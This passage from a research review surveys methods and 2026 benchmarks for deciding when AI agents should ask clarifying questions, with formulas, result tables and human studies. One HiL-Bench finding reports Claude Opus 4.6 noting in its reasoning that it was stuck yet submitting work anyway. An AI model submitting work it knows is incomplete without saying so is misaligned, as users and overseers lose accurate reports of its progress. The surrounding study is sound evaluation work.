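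When the answer was final, calculating value worked better than reducing entropy with the same number of questions. With higher word limits, the information-gain system asked nine questions per conversation without improving on the 0.540 it had reached with about five. But REVOIR beat plain ReAct by only 0.003 on 380 test cases, which could easily be chance, and used about six times as many tokens. Asking helped only a little with every method. Four questions closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap between answering directly and already having the right answer.

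REVOIR looked better with stronger models. With GPT-5.4 mini, the two entropy-based systems' final answers scored about as well as REVOIR's, but the systems asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked hardly any questions and scored lower.

### Letting the user correct mistakes

The right-hand half of the table shows the results when users could object to an answer. REVOIR cut its questions from about four to under two and relied on users' corrections for the rest. The entropy-threshold system instead asked more questions, nearly the maximum of ten.

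Relying on corrections makes sense when they are cheap. Take the request about Sam again, with a user who will accept either version, and suppose that the assistant shows the addressed email before sending it. If a question costs $c$ and a correction costs $k$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{ask first: } 1 - c \qquad\qquad \text{act, then accept a correction: } 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (1 - k) = 1 - 0.3k$$

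If the model asks first, every user has to answer a question, but if it acts first, only 30% of users have to correct it. Acting first is therefore better unless a correction is more than 3.3 times as much trouble as a question. This ratio, $k$, is enormous when the model has already sent an email to a client who shouldn't see it, because the correction comes too late.

REVOIR makes roughly this comparison, but it crudely estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent, regardless of what the answer contains. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR needs fewer questions and corrections in total when users can object. This is true for most of their word limits, but with the tightest limits the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

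The simulated users were also stricter than people. Nine volunteers read conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, so real users would probably have asked for fewer corrections.

### More thinking, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before each ReAct step, over five settings from none to very high. The model asked very few questions at any setting above "low", and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly with more reasoning. Other reasoning models followed a similar trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions with any method, and with nearly all of them it practically stopped asking when it could expect corrections. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a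 better answer, not to consider whether a question would help.

The result that counts most against clarifying questions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With some reasoning switched on and no chance to ask anything, its direct answers scored higher than every method that did ask. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. GPT-5.4 mini named only Edmund Gwenn, from the 1947 film.

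The scoring didn't penalize an answer for covering readings the user hadn't meant. Even so, a list of four actors takes a few seconds to read, probably less time than reading and answering a clarifying question. The formula for the value of asking compares a question with the best available action, which for many factual questions is a short list. An assistant can't cover several readings this way when it sends an email or books a flight.

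### Two questions instead of twenty-two

REVOIR's largest gains came on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which users have hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Llama 3.1 70B controlled the kitchen. The table shows the percentage of preferences the finished meal satisfied, for users whose preferences weren't in the examples or training data.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
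|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Two well-chosen questions helped about as much as 22 indiscriminate ones. These figures come from a version of REVOIR that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the user wants non-dairy milk. Another version weighed complete user profiles against each other. It calculated the value of its questions in the same way, but without examples it satisfied only 33 to 36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct. How a system represents its uncertainty evidently matters at least as much as how it calculates the value of a question. Some of the gain may also come from having an explicit list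 of likely preferences to cook by, whatever the user replies.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose the recipient and the version of the report each had two equally likely options. The assistant would be right a quarter of the time without asking, half the time after one question, and always after two. If each question carried a penalty of 0.3, neither would be worth asking alone, because it would raise the chance of being right by only 0.25. Asking both would be worthwhile, because together they would raise it by 0.75 for a total penalty of 0.6.

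### When the estimates are wrong

The formula is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Dong and colleagues had tested the same idea eight months earlier, in January 2026, with a system that has the model restate its probabilities after each imagined reply. They ran it on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The system did at least as well as the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had chosen each competitor's settings after seeing the results.

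The system asks more questions when the stakes are higher, as it should. Correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, with the same penalty for each question. In a case study, the system kept questioning the patient for several rounds after one with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

The method did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. The table shows its scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks combined, next to those of the best competing method at each penalty level.

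| Cost per question | Best competitor | Competitor's score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

An assistant with accurate estimates should never do worse on average than it would by acting immediately, because it can always choose not to ask. This system did worse when the penalty for asking was highest, so it was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

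Inconsistent probabilities would produce this error. In the earlier example, the model gave the colleague a probability of 0.70, but its estimates after the two possible replies to "Do you mean Sam from the office?" averaged 0.80. The colleague was the better guess after either reply, so if the user will accept either version of the report, the question can't change what the assistant does and has no value. But the formula gives it a value of 0.10 (0.80 minus 0.70), so an assistant that applied a penalty of 0.05 per question would ask it.

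Dong and colleagues checked whether the model's top guess was right as often as its stated probability implied. These probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. The check doesn't cover the probabilities of the other candidates or how probabilities shift after an imagined reply, and the value of a question depends on both.

### What the agent does with the answer

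The standard formula also assumes that the assistant makes the best possible use of the reply, but language models often don't. In Zhang and Choi's translation test, models had to prefer the right one of two French translations of an ambiguous English sentence. Perfect clarifications lowered the accuracy of the two Llama 2 models from 50% to 43% and 41%, so asking those models' questions would have done more harm than good even if it had taken no time or effort.

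The researchers behind CLEAT therefore define value by what a particular agent would actually do. If $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting, $h$ the conversation so far and $z$ the detail to ask about, the *residual query value* is

$$g_\pi(h, z) = Q^\pi(h, z) - V^\pi(h)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected result if the agent asks about $z$ now and $V^\pi$ the expected result if it carries on in its own way. Carrying on may include asking the same thing later, so a question that the agent would have got round to anyway earns little credit. An agent that ignores the reply gets a value of about zero.

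CLEAT measures this difference by continuing the same conversation several times with the question and several times without it, keeping the user's hidden goal fixed. A small predictor learns from these runs to estimate the difference, and the agent trains on them too. The value of a given question changes during training because the agent changes in how well it uses answers and manages without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictor early, results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings where they tried this.

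With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten of its test settings. Its lead was large on travel tasks (63.7% against 50.5% for the next best method), but on some others it was within the variation between training runs. Using predicted value to choose which questions to practice on worked better than using information gain in all six settings where both were tested. In two of those settings, information gain was worse than no guidance.

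The same experiments directly compared Intent-Sim with a simple value gate based on Dong and colleagues' formula, with tuned thresholds for both. Each scored higher in five of the ten settings. On the travel tasks, the value gate scored 49.2%, Intent-Sim 27.6% and the unaided model 26.7%. On a test called Telepathy, the value gate scored 39.0%, below both Intent-Sim (52.0%) and the unaided model (49.1%). The value of asking is the right quantity to use in theory, but relying on a 4B model's rough estimate of it can lower scores.

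The value of a clarifying question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in long automated workflows. When the goal was clarified early, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 0.78, but once the agent had completed 10% of its work, that chance was about the same as with no clarification. Details about inputs stayed useful until about halfway through. After the midpoint, agents that received any clarification did worse than those that never asked.

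Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the user and the agent could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several tasks at once. An agent that looks for the missing detail itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks. But asking immediately becomes more attractive if the agent has unrelated work to do while it waits.

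### When people ask

People seem to make a roughly similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on when people ask clarifying questions.

In the first experiment, 125 participants chose replies for people such as a bartender whose customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bar offered two or four drinks of each of two kinds, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Participants learned either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they were almost certain to want one particular kind. Participants could have the bartender list everything, list one kind or ask what the customer wanted.

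With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know the customer's preference. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. Instead they were more likely to list everything, much as Gemini did with the Santas.

The second experiment tested 120 people with instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was harmless, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Ratings for asking a clarifying question were about 20 points higher with two possibilities than with one, but did not rise further with three. Higher stakes raised them by only 4.5 points, though the effect may have been small because participants only imagined the damage.

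Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the choice by *expected regret*, the amount a person expects to lose by taking the best available action now instead of learning everything first. It equals the value of a question that would remove all doubt. With the original rewards for the report to Sam, it is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret $R$:

$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau (R - c)}}$$

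Fitting the model to the first experiment gave $\tau = 3.6$ and $c = 0.18$. At the average fitted values, it predicts a question about 62% of the time with eight drinks and an unknown preference, 49% with eight drinks and a known one, and 44% with four drinks in either case. With four drinks, knowing the preference doesn't change the regret because listing all four is the best reply whatever the customer wants.

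The model matched how often people asked a clarifying question, and it fitted much better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the penalty for long answers. It was less accurate at predicting which answer people gave when they didn't ask, partly because people favored whichever kind of drink the description mentioned last. The experiments never varied the drawbacks of asking, such as the delay or the embarrassment of having a superior repeat an instruction.

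## Whether models ask when it matters

An AI agent that writes software or plans deliveries may work for hours on a request with several gaps. The agent has to find the gaps, decide which ones to ask about, and use the answers well. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents do this, some with models released in the past few months.

### Software for paying clients

*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had cost the client at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and a folder of files. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and had the complete requirements, and a supervising model checked each reply before the agent received it. The agent could ask unlimited questions before it started programming, but it got no more help after that.

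After the conversation, each agent wrote the software in one run and answered questions in another about what the client wanted, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs were separate because a question about refunds could alert the agent to a requirement it had missed. The software counted as a success only if it passed every acceptance test.

| Model | Software passed all tests | Score on requirement questions |
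|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The order near the top is uncertain because there are only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 58 to 76% for GPT-6 Astra's software and 53 to 72% for Claude Opus 5's. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to identify the requirements and to help write the questions and tests.

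They measured the benefit of asking for two of the weaker models:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, agent can ask | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of this gain probably comes from details a real client wouldn't care about. The acceptance tests require a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format, so an agent that guessed a different but sensible format would fail.

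When questioned after the conversation, the agents were still wrong on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these results show how well models ask when told to. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven older coding agents under similarly favorable conditions. GPT-4o had made 750 short programming problems unclear by removing the goal, removing a technical constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one, so every problem called for a question. In their first replies, the best three agents covered 85 to 87% of the key points. They differed more in how quickly they settled missing details. In longer conversations, GPT-5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average to settle one, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4.

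### Facts that change the plan

An agent with limited time should ask about the details that affect its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. A simulated operator knows several facts that are missing from the request and the records. The agent questions the operator and then submits a plan, and the operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent is told to ask before planning because its first plan counts. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent can't learn everything by asking "Any other constraints?"

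In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that limit. The second fact is a *twin* of the first. It has the same form and sounds just as important, but an agent can safely ignore it.

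A solver identifies which facts matter. It gives each plan $x$ a loss between 0 (the best possible plan) and 1 (a plan that nobody could carry out), then computes the *regret* of each hidden fact $h$:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\big\{\ell_{\text{without } h}(x),\ \ell_{\text{with } h}(x)\big\}$$

Regret is the loss of the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds. It is zero if the same plan is best either way. Regret resembles the value of asking, but it uses the worst case instead of an average, so it doesn't require probabilities. A fact can lower the best achievable result and still have no regret. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the price.

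The table shows the average results for four recent models. An agent could revise its plan up to twice if the operator rejected it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
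| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, more than half of its first plans were unworkable. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that change the best plan and 32 to 41% of the matched facts that don't. This small preference for facts that matter disappeared on 17 large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on the large tasks (11.2 per task) but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

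The comparison with twins is somewhat unfair to the models because the solver knows the hidden facts, while an agent has to choose its questions without knowing them. Vehicle 2's limit of 10:40 doesn't affect the plan, but a limit of 9:30 might have, so asking about vehicle 2 can be sensible even though the answer turns out to be useless. This doesn't explain why the models missed around half or more of the facts that did matter, often when they had messages left.

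Tang, Fan and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 22 of the tasks. People's average reply contained slightly more facts than that of an ordinary simulated operator (1.36 against 1.24), and the agent's first plans were unworkable less often with people (33% against 49%). Even so, after a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's. People often just said that the plan was wrong. These omissions matter most for an agent that acts first and relies on corrections, as REVOIR did when its simulated users could object. Such an agent may need more rounds with real users than with simulated ones. For the main results, the researchers used a simulator adjusted to withhold facts about as often as people do.

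### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may not be able to see the gaps in a request until it has started work. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

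The agents had a tool for asking a human, but a language model answered the questions. It supplied the missing detail if the question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, and the percentage of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: can ask | Database: gaps found | Software: all information given | Software: can ask | Software: gaps found |
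|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The scoring exaggerates these large falls, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Suppose a model has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others. It will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39% on the database tasks. The share of gaps found is the better measure of how well the models ask, but it is also low. No model found half of the gaps in the software tasks, and only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions there targeted a gap.

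When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A detector that reads only the request would presumably miss most of them too. An agent may therefore need to do some of the work to discover what is unclear, but Gulati and colleagues found that clarifying the goal helps most before an agent has done a tenth of its work.

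### Three possible readings

It is hard to judge whether an agent asks at the right moments if nobody knows how many readings a request has. A *reference game* avoids this problem. In the version used in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026), a person describes one of three grids of colored squares, for example with "Bottom left is bright pink", and a model has to pick the right grid. The description has exactly three possible readings and is harder to interpret when the grids have similar colors.

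In the first experiment, the models played without being able to ask clarifying questions. In the second, the prompt told them to ask one when they were uncertain.

| Model | Measure | Similar grids | Medium | Different grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Accuracy without asking | 87% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | Asked a question | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Accuracy without asking | 68% | 75% | 86% |
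| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Asked a question | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy without asking | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Asked a question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-5-mini asked more often when the task was harder. It also tended to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. Without asking, it had answered 71% of those items correctly, compared with 91% of all items. These figures imply that it asked about roughly two fifths of the items it would otherwise have got wrong, though most of its questions were about items it would have got right. Agreement between repeated samples differed much less. With five samples per item, an average of 96% matched the most common answer on the items it asked about, compared with 99% on all items.

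The larger Qwen model asked questions about a quarter of the items, regardless of difficulty. Ali and colleagues judged only 42% of its questions relevant to the task. Others were generic, such as asking which grid the speaker meant. After one of the researchers answered all 116 questions, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. Both Qwen models are old, and newer ones may do better.

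### Asking too much

Telling a model to ask can replace wrong assumptions with needless questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both with a simulated user who has a fixed list of preferences, such as which of two films a question is about. The user corrects any answer that violates a preference, and states a preference when the model asks about it. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment.

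With no instructions about ambiguity, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models tended to answer immediately and made about one wrong assumption per conversation. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 several kinds of guidance. The table shows the results on AmbigQA. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Guidance for GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations |
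|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if Intent-Sim's entropy is high | 62.0% | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Prompt refined from past mistakes | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The plain instruction to ask removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long, and GPT-5.4 often asked about things the user had already settled. Accuracy also fell. On the text-to-SQL benchmark Ambrosia, the share of clean conversations dropped from 36% to 17%. For chart requests, the share of clean conversations rose from 20% to 30%, because those requests left more choices open and more of the questions were useful.

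The refined prompt produced the highest number of clean conversations on all three benchmarks. The researchers wrote it by having an AI tool review 600 earlier conversations and turn the recurring mistakes into instructions. Those 600 conversations came from the same benchmarks, which may have improved the prompt's results. The simulated users were as likely to want an obscure reading of a request as the obvious one, so the models would probably have made fewer wrong assumptions with real users.

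The same trade-off appears in programming. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, samples several programs and asks about the points where they behave differently. It asks many unnecessary questions, as we would expect if programs, like answers, can vary even when the request is clear. CONTRA checks candidate questions before asking them, and it chose questions better than the other methods with all four agents tested.

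A model can have a high success rate and still take too many turns. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points for every extra turn. The reasoning model K2-Think V2 succeeded relatively often but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, an old model with no reasoning mode, came second closest to the best possible score, after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What laboratories publish

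Two leading laboratories say that their models should ask clarifying questions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions among the guideline-level rules, which are defaults that users and developers can override. Neither passage specifies how uncertain the assistant should be, or how serious a mistake would have to be, before it asks.

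Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In data from 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

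Claude also classified why Claude Code stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though some of the choices between approaches must also have depended on what the user wanted.

Independent data suggest that such questions are rare. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, which the researchers note is much less often than Anthropic reported. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Anthropic studied a different group of users and may also have defined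 a request for clarification differently.

A rate of 3% isn't by itself evidence of a problem, because nobody labeled which of the developers' requests were ambiguous. Many turns are small follow-ups with nothing to clarify. The frequent corrections show that Claude Code often did something the user didn't want, but asking first would have prevented only some of them. If a correction takes a few seconds, a developer may prefer it to answering questions.

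### Why models answer instead of asking

Researchers suggest three main explanations for why models ask too little, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Prompts clearly affect whether models ask. One added instruction cut GPT-5.4's wrong assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, so the model could have asked but by default did not. The very low rates that Su and Cardie found came from prompts that requested a direct answer. But inviting a model to ask isn't enough. The agents in Ask2Decide were told that they should ask before planning, and GLM-5.3 Flash still averaged less than one question per task. Giving the two GPT models in HiL-Bench a tool for asking hardly changed the kinds of error they made.

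The HiL-Bench records suggest that these models often failed to notice that anything was missing. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. On the database tasks, 76 to 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from false beliefs that they treated as facts. By contrast, in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures classed as problems of alignment with the task, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is better evidence of "knowing but not showing" than a yes-or-no judgment about an isolated question, because the model raised the problem itself while doing the task. However, it still depends on a language model's classification of the records.

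The explanation based on training is plausible but has the least direct support. Most benchmarks for agents supply complete instructions and reward only the finished work, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks. Trinh and colleagues argue that ordinary training has the same flaw, since it rewards completed tasks and responses that people like, and doesn't penalize a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. They didn't test this. A direct test would compare how often a model asks before and after such training. Further training can make models ask better questions, which is consistent with the argument but would also be true if the models had never learned to ask.

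The effect of reasoning on how often models ask is also unclear. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more, but *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked more than other models did.

It may also be sensible for models not to ask in some cases. The same study found that people don't usually ask when someone's wording is ambiguous. Speakers mostly seemed to leave the ambiguity in deliberately to keep the conversation short, and it caused a later problem in only one of the situations examined. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. The models didn't do this, although it would suit many tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

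### Training models to ask

In a common form of training, people or models compare two responses to the same request, and the language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who sees only the next message may well prefer "Atlanta" to "Which Georgia do you mean?", because only the first contains an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) developed a way to judge a question by what happens after it. As *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* summarises the method, it works roughly like this:

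1. For an ambiguous request, a model simulates several users, each with a different reading in mind.
2. Each simulated user replies to each candidate clarifying question.
3. The assistant answers the original request with that reply in view.
4. Training favors the question that best helps the assistant reach the answer each user wanted.

If two users ask for the capital of Georgia, one meaning the country and the other the US state, asking "The country or the US state?" would lead to the right answer for both. Asking "Why do you want to know?" might not help with either. Answering "Atlanta" would satisfy only the user who meant the state.

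*Learning to Clarify* extends the idea to conversations with several questions and users who may lose patience. The researchers split a detailed description of an image into separate details and hide some of them. A model rewrites the rest as a natural request, such as one for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what it asks. The assistant then writes a new description, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovers, weighted by importance. For example, if two details with importance 0.9 and 0.3 are missing, recovering only the first earns 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. If the simulated user stops answering early, an assistant that began with trivial questions earns less than one that began with important ones.

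Seventy-six people then used the assistants in 456 sessions. With the trained model, they matched a reference image significantly better while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time. This is unusually good evidence because the users were real and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But the participants had an image to copy, so they knew what they wanted in more detail than most users do.

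Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which questions are worth asking about software requests. Removing details from bug reports and feature requests reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to matter most, although the differences between types of information were within the margin of error. A question is also useful only if the user can answer it. Someone reporting a bug can say which URL appears in an error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of the cache manager.

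Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8B model, CLARITI, with rewards for asking relevant questions that users could answer and for not repeating itself. An agent given the answers to CLARITI's questions solved 36.8% of the tasks, as many as with GPT-5's questions, though CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. They also found that extra questions often didn't help or made results worse, because they added irrelevant information to the agent's instructions. GPT-5 played the user and could consult the full report, so a real user might have answered fewer of the questions.

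Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it found. Without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

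The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so a model could improve by learning that there is always something to ask about. The training requests for CLARITI and the image assistant also lacked details. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, mixed in an equal number of questions that their model already answered correctly. Without complete requests in the training and test data, we can't tell whether a model that has learned to ask good questions has also learned when not to ask.
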